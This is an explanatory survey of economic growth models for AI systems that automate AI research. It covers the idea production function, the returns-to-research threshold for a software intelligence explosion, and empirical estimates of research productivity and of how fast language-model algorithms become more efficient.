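# Estimating research productivity and self-improvement parameters for models of growth under AGI

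## The growth model and the parameters it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, including research on AI itself. If AI systems take over that research, every improvement in AI also improves the workforce that makes the next improvement. Economists and AI researchers study this loop with growth models, which were originally built to explain how research makes economies more productive. The same model can produce runaway progress, steady exponential progress or a slowdown, depending on the values of a few parameters.

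As early as 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some input to research runs short. The disagreement is largely about how much extra progress results from extra research.

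### The idea production function

The economist Charles I. Jones introduced the central equation in 1995 to describe productivity growth in an economy, and researchers have since used it for computing hardware, agriculture and medicine. It treats new ideas as the output of a process that has inputs, hence its name, the idea production function. For AI it reads:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power ("compute") needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. If training a model to some standard took 100 units of compute last year and takes 50 this year, A has doubled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises, or the rate of discovery. R is research effort, which combines people, AI labour and the compute for experiments into one quantity. The constant δ only sets the scale. The exponents λ and β determine how progress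 responds to effort and to past progress.

Both describe elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that a 1% change in one input causes when the other inputs stay constant. In a product of powers, like this equation, each input's elasticity is its exponent.

The duplication parameter λ is the elasticity of the rate of discovery with respect to research effort. If a laboratory doubles its research effort overnight, discoveries arrive twice as fast when λ = 1, but only about 1.4 times as fast when λ = 0.5, because some of the new researchers pursue the same ideas as the old ones.

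The difficulty parameter β is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which gives the proportional growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

g_A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If research effort stays constant, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). The growth rate halves if β = 1 and stays the same if β = 0, as Paul Romer's 1990 growth model assumes. Many economics papers write φ for 1 − β, which can mislead readers. At β = 0.5, φ is also 0.5 and positive, so past discoveries help researchers make new ones, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate from falling.

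So long as β is above zero, then, a constant research effort yields ever slower proportional growth. To keep efficiency growing at a steady rate, research effort has to grow as well. A period in which both grow at constant rates is a balanced growth path. Along such a path g_A is constant, so the rise in R^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β). Writing g_R for the growth rate of research effort, that means λ·g_R = β·g_A, or:

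r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

This ratio, r, is the returns to research. If r is 0.5, research effort has to double twice for efficiency to double once.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, also solve the equation for periods when growth is uneven. The increase in A^β between two dates is proportional to the sum of R^λ over that period. This is why researchers often describe r in terms of cumulative effort. When research effort grows exponentially, each doubling of cumulative effort brings r doublings of efficiency in the long run. If a laboratory instead keeps the same staff until its cumulative effort has doubled, the gain approaches 1/β doublings. λ drops out because the staff get in each other's way no more than before.

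### What changes when AI does the research

Until now R has come largely from outside the equation. Laboratories hired more people and bought more chips, and neither depended much on the level of A. Suppose instead that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. The simplest assumption is that research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, R = c·A for some constant c. Putting this into the growth-rate equation gives:

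g_A = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Everything on the right-hand side is constant except A, so the sign of λ − β determines how the growth rate changes. If λ is larger than β (r above 1), the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If the two are equal (r = 1), growth stays exponential. If λ is smaller (r below 1), the growth rate falls, although A itself keeps rising. The first case is a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. When better software drives this acceleration on a fixed stock of compute, researchers call it a software intelligence explosion.

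When the AI workforce's cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency doubles r times, and so does the workforce that the chips can run. The next doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work. If the workforce has more than doubled, it finishes that work in less time than the previous doubling took, and if it has less than doubled, it takes longer.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives a numerical example. A system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that, so its inputs grow by 2 units, or 1%. Later it has 400 units of input. If it produces 40 units of output, it reinvests 4, and growth is still 1%. But if it produces 80, it reinvests 8, and growth rises to 2%. At 800 units of input and 320 of output, growth reaches 4%. In this accelerating case, output doubles twice for each doubling of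 input, so r is 2.

The same arithmetic illustrates the threshold at r = 1 in the AI equation. Take λ = 1 and suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. With β = 0.5, so that r = 2, the next two doublings take about 8.5 and 6 months. With β = 1, so that r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months. With β = 2, so that r = 0.5, the second doubling takes 24 months and the third takes 48. Published estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1, so acceleration and slowdown are both plausible.

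The ratio r = λ/β alone determines which regime applies, but the sizes of λ and β also affect how sharply growth changes within a regime, since λ − β = β·(r − 1). For example, if r = 2, each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate by about 7% when β = 0.1 and by 100% when β = 1.

### Where Good's inference fails

The case with r = 0.5 satisfies Good's premise, since machines do all the design work and produce better machines. But each doubling takes twice as long as the last, because the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the number of searchers. Good's argument shows that a feedback loop exists. An explosion also requires the loop to be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't determine whether it is.

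Acceleration does not have to last once it starts. If λ and β are constant and r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, and efficiency becomes infinite in finite time. No physical system does this. Forethought expects r to drop below 1 eventually, as a technology nears its physical limits, so that accelerating growth is only the early part of an S-shaped curve. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use "intelligence explosion" only for the mathematical case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time, and "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker condition, which may be temporary.

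They also describe how a lapse could come early. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary steps, each of which uses half the compute, and that AI is good at improving only the second. Even if AI reduces the compute needed for the second step to zero, the total falls by half and A doubles just once. Further progress is then limited by the first step. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, low-level code that runs a chip at 50% of its capacity can improve by at most a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt.

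### Tasks, bottlenecks and substitution

The threshold at r = 1 depends on the strong assumption that AI does every part of the research. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), worked out what happens when it does only some. They divide research into many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of input replaces the other. The scarce input limits output however plentiful the other becomes if σ is below 1, but not if σ is above 1.

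When β is above zero, the effect of a one-time increase in the share of automated tasks depends heavily on σ. If σ is below 1, technology reaches a higher level but its long-run growth rate doesn't change, because the tasks people still do limit growth. If σ equals 1, the long-run growth rate rises permanently. If σ is above 1, growth explodes under fairly general conditions even without the extra automation, because research can continue without people. This is one reason Aghion and colleagues treat σ below 1 as the natural case. If σ were above 1, growth would already have exploded in an economy that has been accumulating machines for two centuries.

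With σ below 1, gradual automation can still raise the growth rate. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers work on fewer and fewer tasks, so the number of researchers per task grows exponentially. Growth settles on a balanced path that is faster than it would have been without automation, but it doesn't explode. An explosion in this case requires machines to do all the tasks. Aghion and colleagues find that, once machines do, output becomes infinite in finite time if φ is positive. They set λ to 1, so a positive φ means β below 1 and r above 1, the same threshold as before. However, the machines in their model are capital that the economy builds up over time, whereas the software case holds the number of chips fixed.

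A fuller model therefore needs the share of research tasks that AI can do and the value of σ. The most important substitution here may be between research labour and experimental compute, the computing power that laboratories use for research runs, rather than between AI and people. If a million AI researchers have to share the same chips for their experiments, a small σ between labour and compute could stop the self-improvement loop even after AI can do every research task.

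### How research effort responds to better AI

The assumption R = c·A hides another step. Better algorithms first have to produce more capable AI, and more capable AI then has to add to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues give each link its own elasticity. Write C for AI capability, ε(C,A) for the percentage rise in capability from 1% more efficiency, and ε(R,C) for the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more capability. Without outside inputs growing, a 1% rise in efficiency changes the rate of discovery in two ways: directly by (1 − β)%, and through the AI workforce by λ·ε(R,C)·ε(C,A)%. Growth accelerates if the two add up to more than 1%. Rearranged, for β above zero, the condition is:

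r · ε(R,C) · ε(C,A) > 1

If the last two terms multiply to 1, the condition is simply that r must exceed 1. If a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.5% to research effort, r must exceed 2. Cunningham and colleagues judge the response of research effort to be the hardest of the three terms to measure. It is also the one that AGI would change most. When a laboratory divides its spending to get the most research for its money, the elasticity of research effort with respect to an input equals that input's share of spending. If AI labour accounts for a tenth of research spending, 1% more of it adds about 0.1% to research effort, so the loop is weak at that stage whatever the value of r. AI's share can rise as it takes over more tasks, but if σ is below 1, adding more AI labour to a fixed set of tasks pushes the share back down.

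Even a strong feedback loop in algorithmic progress might not speed up the wider economy to the same degree. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capability that helps with AI research from the broad capability that raises economic output. Narrow capability could accelerate gains in algorithmic efficiency while broad capability lags, for instance because data for many practical jobs is scarce.

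### When compute grows too

Holding compute fixed isolates the software loop, but the condition is artificial. Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, offered an early formal model of the transition to advanced AI, centred on compute. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the analysis to a network of research sectors, where progress in one sector makes research in others more productive and higher output pays for further research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns.

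Extra feedback loops can lower the r needed for explosive growth below 1. Erdil and colleagues give an example in which capital does the research and output funds more capital. If α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, growth explodes when r + α exceeds 1. With α at one third, an r just over two thirds would be enough. An r below 1 therefore rules out a software intelligence explosion under the simple assumptions, but it doesn't rule out accelerating growth through more chips and factories.

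### The parameters and the data for them

Cunningham and colleagues list data that could help estimate most of these quantities, much of which only AI companies hold. Separating λ from β with the methods of Erdil and colleagues also requires at least four dated readings of efficiency and a record of research effort between them, with more readings if the data are noisy.

| Symbol | Meaning | Data that could measure it |
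|---|---|---|
| g_A | Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency | Training compute of successive models that reach the same performance |
| g_R | Growth rate of research effort | Growth in researchers, experimental compute and AI labour, weighted by spending on each; or total research spending after correction for input prices |
| λ | Duplication: rise in the rate of discovery from 1% more research effort at one time | Frequent readings of effort and efficiency, ideally with abrupt changes in effort that have an outside cause |
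| β | Difficulty: how fast further proportional gains get harder | Long records of effort and efficiency for the same technology |
| r = λ/β | Returns to research | g_A divided by g_R on a balanced growth path; a statistical fit of the whole equation elsewhere |
| σ | Ease of replacing one research input with another, such as compute with labour | Experiments that give teams random amounts of labour and compute; surveys that ask managers what twice the staff or twice the compute would bring |
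| No standard symbol | Share of research tasks that AI can do | Tests of AI on real training problems; records of which technical advances AI produced |
| ε(R,C) | Response of research effort to AI capability | Randomised trials of researchers with weaker and stronger models; share of research spending that goes to running AI |
| ε(C,A) | Response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency | Capability scores of models trained at several scales with older and newer algorithms |

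## What older technologies show about research productivity

Estimating the idea production function requires long records of research effort and its results. Modern AI is too young to have them, but older technologies have records spanning forty years or more. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) assembles the best-known set, covering the US economy as a whole, computer chips, crops and medicine. In almost every case, research effort rose steeply while growth per researcher kept falling. But the paper's figures put the returns to research far below the threshold of 1 for the whole economy and far above it for chips.

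### Growth per researcher

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers who work on it. If a thousand researchers once raised a crop's yield by 2% a year and the same growth now takes ten thousand, research productivity has fallen by a factor of ten, even though yields rise as fast as ever. In the notation of the idea production function, research productivity is g_A/R. When λ = 1:

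g_A/R = δ · A^(−β)

Each 1% rise in A lowers research productivity by about β%. Bloom and colleagues therefore calculate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology improves. This doesn't require a balanced growth path, but it does require λ = 1. If researchers duplicate each other's work, that duplication causes part of the fall in growth per researcher, and the calculated β is too high.

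Bloom and colleagues generally estimate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. If spending rises tenfold while wages rise fivefold, the effective number of researchers doubles. This method converts spending on laboratory equipment into an equivalent number of researchers and avoids counting a pay rise as extra research. For the US economy, they measure spending as investment in intellectual property from the national accounts, and the wage as the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

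For the whole economy, the measure of research output is total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. From the 1930s to the 2000s, the effective number of researchers in the United States rose by a factor of 23 while TFP growth slowed, and research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or about 5.1% a year.

For chips, the output is the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Under Moore's law, this number has doubled about every two years, a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues count the research of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers, and find that the same doubling now requires more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year.

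Research productivity for crops can be measured as growth in yield per acre divided by the number of researchers, who are counted in two ways. The narrow count covers only work that improves the plant, such as breeding and genetic modification, and the broad count adds research on pesticides and herbicides. Research productivity for corn fell by 9.9% a year on the narrow count and 6.2% on the broad one. For cotton, it rose slightly on the broad count.

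In medicine, new drug approvals per effective researcher fell by about 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015. For individual diseases, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. Across all cancers, research productivity fell by only 0.6% a year when they counted publications, but by 5.7% when they counted trials.

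Their summary table gives a β for most of the other cases, and with λ = 1 the returns to research are simply 1/β.

| Technology and measure of output | Fall in research productivity per year | β | r if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, TFP | 5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Chips, transistor density | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Semiconductor industry, TFP | 5.6% | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| US agriculture, TFP | 3.7% | 2.2 | 0.45 |
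| Corn yields, narrow count of research | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn yields, broad count of research | 6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |

### Why chips and the whole economy differ

The r for chips is more than fifteen times the r for the economy. Transistor density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, whereas total factor productivity took about three doublings of research effort to double once.

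In the simple software feedback loop, progress would slow down with the economy's β of 3.1 and speed up with the chip industry's β of 0.2. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the next would take more than four years with the economy's value and about seven months with the chip industry's.

Chips have the higher r even though their research productivity fell faster, because chips improved so much more. Research productivity in chips fell 6.8% a year while density grew 35% a year, so each doubling of density made further progress only slightly harder. In the economy, research productivity fell 5.1% a year while TFP grew less than 2% a year.

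Growth in research inputs explains little of the gap between the US economy and chips. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the number of effective researchers in the US economy grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, and the corresponding figure for chips is about 7%. TFP grew by 1.41% a year, while transistor density grew by about 35%.

Part of this difference comes from the units. TFP covers haircuts and nursing as well as electronics, so a doubling in one technology raises it only a little. Transistor density covers a single technology, and it measures a physical quantity rather than its value to users. If that value rises only with the square root of density, r measured by value is half of r measured by density. For example, when Bloom and colleagues use the semiconductor industry's TFP instead of transistor density, β doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and r falls from 5 to 2.5.

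Ideas may also have been easier to find in chips. Engineers knew for decades that smaller transistors would be better, and few other parts of the economy had such a clear direction for improvement. Each generation of chips also gave engineers better computers for designing the next.

AI research arguably resembles chip research. Algorithmic efficiency, like transistor density, is an engineering measure of how much a fixed resource can do. It belongs to one field, it has improved quickly, and a modest number of organisations do much of the research. If the economy-wide r is low mainly because TFP includes services that improve slowly, such as haircuts and nursing, it is a poor guide to r for AI research.

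The case for the economy-wide figure is that general AI has to perform many kinds of task, and progress on them may be uneven. Erdil and colleagues note that software progress is hard to reduce to one number, because an innovation may save more compute in large applications than in small ones, and the compute needed to pass a narrow benchmark may fall while the compute needed for a broader one barely changes. If r for a narrow measure of efficiency is similar to r for chips, it might therefore exaggerate how quickly AI improves as a researcher.

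Chips seem to be a better analogy for algorithmic efficiency itself than for the full feedback loop, which also depends on how much efficiency gains raise AI capability and how much capability gains raise research effort. Growth accelerates if the product of these two elasticities exceeds 0.2 when r = 5, or about 3 when r = 0.32. An r estimated from transistor density is of little use for AI unless we also know these elasticities, and chip industry records don't contain them.

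### Duplication and spillovers across many studies

Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1 when they estimate β. Other economists have estimated the two exponents separately, and two meta-analyses combine their results.

Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, examine estimates of φ, the exponent that measures how strongly past knowledge helps to produce new knowledge (equal to 1 − β). They find the average estimate is below one but close to it, so β is small and positive. Estimates tend to be higher when a study accounts for foreign inputs, and lower when it covers only rich economies or uses regional data.

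In 2020 the same two economists published a companion meta-analysis on duplication, in which λ averaged only about 0.2. At that value, doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery by about 15%. Erdil and colleagues read the low average as evidence that research is hard to do in parallel.

Together, the two averages do not determine whether r is above or below 1, because a small error in φ produces a large error in r when β is small. If φ is 0.9, then β is 0.1 and r is 2. If φ is 0.7, then β is 0.3 and r is about 0.67. Both values of φ could reasonably count as close to 1.

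A φ close to one also seems to contradict the results for the US economy, where a β of 3.1 implies a φ of −2.1. The assumption about duplication explains some of the conflict. If λ is 0.2, crowding accounts for most of the fall in research productivity since the 1930s, and the same growth rates imply a β of roughly 1 and a φ of roughly 0. But λ falls proportionally more than β, so r also falls, to about 0.2, which makes the economy-wide evidence slightly less favourable to acceleration.

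Much of the remaining conflict probably arises because many of these studies use patents to measure knowledge. Doubling a country's patent stock doesn't double its productivity, so a φ estimated from patents needn't match one estimated from TFP. Neves and Sequeira find lower spillovers when the pool of knowledge is measured by something other than the patent stock.

The average λ is also open to doubt. Random errors in measuring research effort push estimates of λ towards zero, because some of the recorded variation in effort is not real. Estimates tend to be higher in studies that use instrumental variables, a technique that isolates changes in research effort with an outside cause and can correct for such errors. This suggests that 0.2 may be too low. However, the meta-analysis found some publication bias, a tendency for journals to favour certain results, which can distort an average.

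A firm may benefit from spillovers, meaning research that its competitors or suppliers pay for. *What do we know about R&D spillovers and productivity?*, another meta-analysis, found that spillovers had a positive effect on productivity on average, usually smaller than the effect of a firm's own research. Among studies with enough statistical power, the average effect was too small to matter in practice, although it was large among firms, industries and countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. This result bears on which researchers to count, although it doesn't estimate φ. If spillovers are large, counting only the researchers in one industry misses part of the effort behind its progress.

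### How much the US data can establish

Erdil and colleagues tested the economy-wide result on Bloom and colleagues' own data. The simplest estimate of r is the ratio of the two growth rates, 1.41% to 5.15%, which is 0.27. They also fitted the full idea production function, with random fluctuations added, to annual data from 1948 to 2014. Ordinary linear regression was unsuitable because it requires productivity to rise in every period, and US TFP fell between 1976 and 1983.

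The best fit had λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, for an r of about 0.25. The standard errors were about 0.8 for λ and 2.5 for β, so both estimates are very imprecise. The number of researchers and productivity both rose smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, which makes it hard to separate the effect of more researchers from that of past progress. For separating λ from β, the 67 years of data carry about as much information as three independent observations.

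Their ratio is easier to estimate if research effort has some effect. Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resamples of the data. In six of them λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. In the other 94, the median r was 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.06. This is well below 1 and close to Bloom and colleagues' 0.32.

The proviso is serious, however, because a test of λ = 0 gave a p-value of 0.13, so the data cannot rule out, at the usual significance level, that the measured number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The finding that ideas get harder to find depends on such an effect. If extra researchers speed up progress, something must have offset their growing numbers, and rising difficulty is the natural candidate, but if they don't, there is no offset to explain.

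A failed test is weak evidence that research has no effect, especially with so little independent variation in the data. There are also good reasons outside these two series to believe that research drives technology, but Erdil and colleagues are right that the belief has to rest on those reasons. They extend the criticism to the other technologies in Bloom and colleagues' paper. The narrow standard error on r is therefore conditional on a causal link that the data barely support.

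### What counts as an idea

TFP growth is the residual output growth that economists don't attribute to labour or capital. New ideas are only one source of it. TFP also rises when capital moves from badly run firms to better ones, even without any new technology. And it can fall, as it did in the United States in the late 1970s, though nobody thinks the country was losing ideas then.

The residual also depends on how economists estimate everything else, including the value of education, labour and capital's shares of income, and GDP itself. Erdil and colleagues cite China, where one estimate put TFP growth at 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004, while another, using a different GDP series, put it near zero. Dividing these estimates by the same growth in research effort gives a substantial r in the first case and an r near zero in the second. US data are less disputed, but the ratio is just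 as sensitive to estimated TFP growth.

Patents record inventions more directly, but a legal reform that makes them easier to obtain can raise their number without any extra discoveries. Some studies instead use patents to measure research effort. In those studies, such a reform makes apparent effort jump without a matching rise in productivity, so the estimated λ is too low.

*Should-Read*, a short Equitable Growth comment on an earlier version of Bloom and colleagues' paper, argues that nothing makes constant percentage growth the natural benchmark. If a fixed team of breeders adds two bushels per acre to yields every year, its output in bushels is constant, but its percentage contribution shrinks as yields rise, and so does its research productivity by Bloom and colleagues' definition. Whether ideas have become harder to find therefore depends partly on how research productivity is defined.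 For AI that does its own research, though, percentages are the right unit, because if research effort is proportional to efficiency, a constant absolute gain in efficiency adds an ever smaller fraction to the AI workforce.

### Who counts as a researcher

Research effort is often harder to measure than output. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include artificial light, which has a long price record. But electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper, and Bloom and colleagues couldn't construct a data series covering all the research involved. They chose their cases largely by whether they could match a technology to its research. This may favour technologies with a well-defined research community, which AI may lack because it draws on mathematics, software engineering and chip design.

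Even in a well-defined field, it is unclear which researchers to count. In computer chess, they could be the developers of the leading chess programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. Narrow groups often grow faster in a new field because they start from almost nothing. Counting only a narrow group then gives faster growth in research effort, and so a lower r for the same progress. This is one reason the two estimates for corn differ. Leaving out inputs can have the opposite effect. If the compute for experiments grows faster than the number of researchers, counting only people makes the estimate of r too high.

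In 2021, critics objected to Bloom and colleagues' choice of inputs, especially for Moore's law, and argued that other reasonable ways of counting them would change the results. Erdil and colleagues think the weak link between researchers and TFP strengthens this criticism.

Dividing spending by wages also doesn't account for any change in the average researcher's ability. Male college graduates were a much smaller group in 1949 than in 2015. Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2023 that the researchers a field adds as it expands may be less productive than those it already had. If so, true research effort has grown more slowly than the wage-adjusted count, and r is higher than Bloom and colleagues' figures imply. This bias may matter less for automated research, since copies of the same AI system have the same ability.

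Delays between research and results distort the ratio whenever the growth rate of research effort changes. A new drug commonly takes more than ten years to go from the laboratory to approval. If research effort grows steadily, a constant delay does not distort the ratio, because effort grew at the same rate ten years ago as it does today. But if that growth rate has recently risen from 5% to 10% a year, today's discoveries still reflect the 5% growth, and an economist who divides their growth rate by 10% will report half the true r. Shorter delays in software reduce this problem but do not remove it, because AI companies can expand their research much faster than 5% a year.

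Technology can keep advancing at a low economy-wide r as long as research effort keeps growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of global research effort at under 5% a year, which at an r of 0.32 would support steady technological growth of up to 1.6% a year. It also argues that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans, so overall research effort should grow much faster once AI's contribution rivals that of people. If effective research effort then grew by 50% a year, the same r would eventually support technological growth of 16% a year. However, AI labour would have to keep growing from some other source, such as more chips, because an r of 0.32 is too low for the simple feedback loop to sustain this growth.

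## How fast AI algorithms become more efficient

Researchers cannot observe the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_A, directly, so they infer it from roughly how well AI models perform and how much compute developers used to train them. They subtract the improvement explained by extra compute and attribute the residual to better algorithms, much as economists estimate total factor productivity. Most estimates for language models are that efficiency grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. The margins of error are wide, and much of the measured gain may have depended on compute growing at the same time.

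### Progress as a residual

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 100 units of compute and, two years later, a better one with 400 units. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken 3,600 units. The new algorithms therefore need one ninth as much compute for the same performance, so A has tripled each year. The 100 and 400 units come from the laboratory's own records, but the 3,600 is an estimate, usually from a scaling law, which is an equation fitted to many training runs that relates a model's performance to its size and the amount of data it learns from.

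Researchers can also measure efficiency gains by rerunning old methods, if they are still available. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, reimplemented published image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. They suggested that if efficiency only doubled every five years, that would be a clear sign of a slowdown.

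The size of a residual depends on which inputs one subtracts. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, explain AI progress with two inputs, compute and the number of researchers. They treat the residual as fluctuating around a constant, and growth in the two inputs alone fits several long-run measures of progress reasonably well. This is consistent with the finding that algorithms improve quickly, because if researchers cause that improvement, counting them as an input leaves little for the residual. To estimate g_A, one should subtract only compute, because the idea production function already includes researchers in R. But then everything else that improves performance, including better training data, also counts as algorithmic progress.

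### Estimates from published models

Later papers usually compare their results with those of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They start from a scaling law for a model's loss, L, which measures its error in predicting text:

L = a/N^p + b/D^q

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. To represent better algorithms, Ho and colleagues multiply N and D by factors that grow exponentially with a model's publication date. A newer model with a billion parameters then performs like an older one with more than a billion. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the growth rates of the two factors add up to g_A.

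"Algorithmic progress in language models" compiles results for more than 400 models on three standard text collections and analyzes the 231 that had enough information. After testing about 90 versions of its equation for performance on models held out of the fit, the paper estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year (interval: 1.8 to 6.4). Pooling the ten best versions gives a similar halving time of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

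The estimate is imprecise partly because developers adopted better algorithms and larger compute budgets at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the estimated pace implies a total gain of about 22,000 times, but Ho and colleagues caution that they observe no gain even half that large in their data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite a note in which Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for the link between compute and measured efficiency might cut the total about tenfold. Over nine years, that would lower the annual gain only from about 3 times to about 2.4 times. The returns to research, r, depend on the growth rate, not the cumulative total, so r would fall by a little under a quarter.

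Predicting text is only a proxy for useful work. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, therefore use the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes with 50% probability. If g_Y is the growth rate of the time horizon, g_T the growth rate of training compute, and e the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, then:

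g_A = g_Y/e − g_T

They estimate e from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same algorithms. The result is about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by a little over a third.

METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. With e at 0.45, the formula implies that compute and algorithms together had the same effect as multiplying compute by nearly 14 each year. The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1 times a year, which leaves a factor of 3.3 for algorithms. These figures are rounded, and Whitfill and colleagues' own calculation gives 3.5. Unlike the estimate from text prediction, theirs includes gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent.

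Their 95% interval runs from 1.9× to 37× a year, largely because small changes in e have large effects. In the rounded example, an e of 0.6 lowers the residual to about 1.8× a year, while an e of 0.35 raises it to about 7×. The calculation is even less reliable for faster recent progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the time horizon's doubling time as four to seven months. With a four-month doubling time and all else equal, the formula gives about 24× a year. Algorithmic progress probably didn't speed up that much. The elasticity comes from two older model families and may no longer apply, or developers may be focusing more of their training on the kinds of software task that METR uses.

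*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reduces the dependence on any one test by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. The research organisation Epoch AI uses a rescaled version of this scale for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The paper uses the capability estimates to derive rates of algorithmic progress that are higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The scale covers a long period because new benchmarks can replace those on which models already score close to 100%. It assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which is only partly true. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, do better than the scale predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

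More recently, Cunningham and colleagues reported that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to the loss of the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is a reduction of about 2.5 times a year, close to the older benchmark. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and gains at that scale may differ from gains at the frontier.

### Gains that grow with scale

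Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain by measuring the effects of individual innovations. They trained small language models with and without particular innovations and measured how much extra compute the older methods needed. Most innovations saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times over the LSTM, the leading type of network before the transformer replaced it in 2017, but the measured gain was only 7.9 times. Including rough estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and models that use only part of their network for each word brought the total to about 76 times.

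Most of the missing gain appears only at larger scales. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, the part of the loss that training can reduce fell in proportion to compute^(−0.067) for LSTMs and compute^(−0.093) for transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Given these exponents, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

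At the compute budgets of notable 2023 models, the switch to transformers accounts for an extrapolated 352-fold gain in efficiency. Correcting how developers divide compute between model size and data accounts for a further 3.7-fold gain. The rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 used too little data, and the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule corrected this. At the largest scales, the error reduces efficiency more as budgets grow, so this gain also depends on scale.

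Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes contribute a factor of 1,309, which is 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The first version of the paper gave 6,930 for the total and about 2,700 for the two changes. These totals are very sensitive to small errors, because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters and the paper extrapolates the results to compute budgets many thousands of times larger. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives a total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total is more secure, because it holds in every variant.

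Tiny training runs gained much less from better algorithms. For a budget of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have become only about 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law over ten years.

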